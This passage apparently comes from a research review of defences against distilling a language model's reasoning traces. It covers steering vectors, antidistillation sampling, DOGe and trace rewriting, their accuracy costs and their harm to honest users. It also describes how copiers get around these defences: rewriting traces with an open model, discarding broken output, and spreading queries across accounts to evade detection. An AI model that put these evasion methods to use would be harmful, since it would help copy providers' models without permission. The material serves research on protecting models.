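The provider does not ask the model for a style in words, since a user could tell it to ignore that instruction. The provider instead has the teacher answer 200 problems normally and again in the style, and averages the difference in its activations, the numbers passing between its layers. This difference, scaled to length 1, is a steering vector v. During generation the service replaces the activation a at chosen layers with

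a + α · ‖a‖ · v

where ‖a‖ is the length of a and α is between 0.03 and 0.1. The push is therefore 3% to 10% of the activation's own size. When a user's instructions demanded plain everyday English, a model prompted to use jargon dropped it, but a steered model kept going.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay used Gemma 3 12B as the teacher. On GSM8K, three of the four students lost 9% to 11% of accuracy and the strongest lost 6% to 7%, while the teacher's accuracy hardly changed. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions. These losses are modest next to the 23 points in the first tests of antidistillation sampling. But after they discarded traces that looped or had no final answer, the three defences had similar effects. This fits Libon and colleagues' finding that much of antidistillation sampling's apparent strength came from unusable output that a copier can discard.

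They also tried two ways of cleaning the styled traces. Rewording them with DIPPER, a program that paraphrases and reorders paragraphs, did not help the copier. Rewriting them with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, made them easy to distil. The prompt did not mention the styles and only told the model to give the same facts and steps in plain language, without irrelevant passages. Traces that had contained digressions, false starts or jargon became especially good training data, perhaps because they were long and held more detail.

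The other weak point is the detector, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume exists but do not build. In their simulation, the defence had a clear effect only when it changed at least 75% of the copier's traces. At 50% or less, the student did about as well as with no defence. A copier who kept half of their queries unflagged by spreading them over many accounts would lose almost nothing. Ngo and Chattopadhyay did not measure the harm to honest users flagged by mistake, who would receive digressions and false starts without being told why.

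### What copiers and honest users pay

Accuracy alone understates how much a defence worsens answers for users, because a correct final answer can follow an unreadable trace. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate traces from 1 to 5 on whether a reader could identify and check each step. Product-of-Experts produced more high-scoring traces than antidistillation sampling on both datasets and stayed closer to the undefended teacher. A person who rated 30 of the traces without knowing their source mostly agreed with Claude's ratings.

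Ngo and Chattopadhyay counted faults in the Gemma teacher's answers, using mild settings of the older defences. With antidistillation sampling, 10.4% of answers fell into loops and 19.5% lacked a final answer. The figures were 4.5% and 4.9% for DOGe and 0.5% and 1.0% for their own method. DOGe's answers to a small test set were also about six times as long as normal ones, which cancelled its advantage in speed.

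*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that evaluators should test how fluent and usable a defended trace is, as well as the teacher's accuracy. Newer methods try to do less visible damage. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of a trace to make the defence harder to detect. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) edits the whole trace after it is generated. It reports that this raised the teacher's accuracy on general-knowledge tests, while antidistillation sampling and DOGe both lowered it, and that the student did little better than guessing on one of the tests. Allouah and colleagues found that this kind of rewriting can significantly reduce trace quality, and noted that the paper's evaluation did not include a student that weights its traces.

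These defences make copying harder, since the copier may need twice the queries, a second model to clean the text, or a stage of reinforcement learning. But the extra queries in these experiments number only in the thousands, the cleaning model is free to download, and a competitor building a strong model would probably use reinforcement learning anyway. The copier does this extra work once, while a provider that defends every answer spends 1.6 to 3.9 times the usual generation time on all of them. Defending only the answers given to flagged users therefore looks like the better tradeoff, provided the detector works.

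Withholding information also makes answers less useful to legitimate users. Javaheri and colleagues observe that a researcher who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a copier who wants to train a model on it. They suggest that examining batches of queries could be a more effective defence than altering each answer separately.
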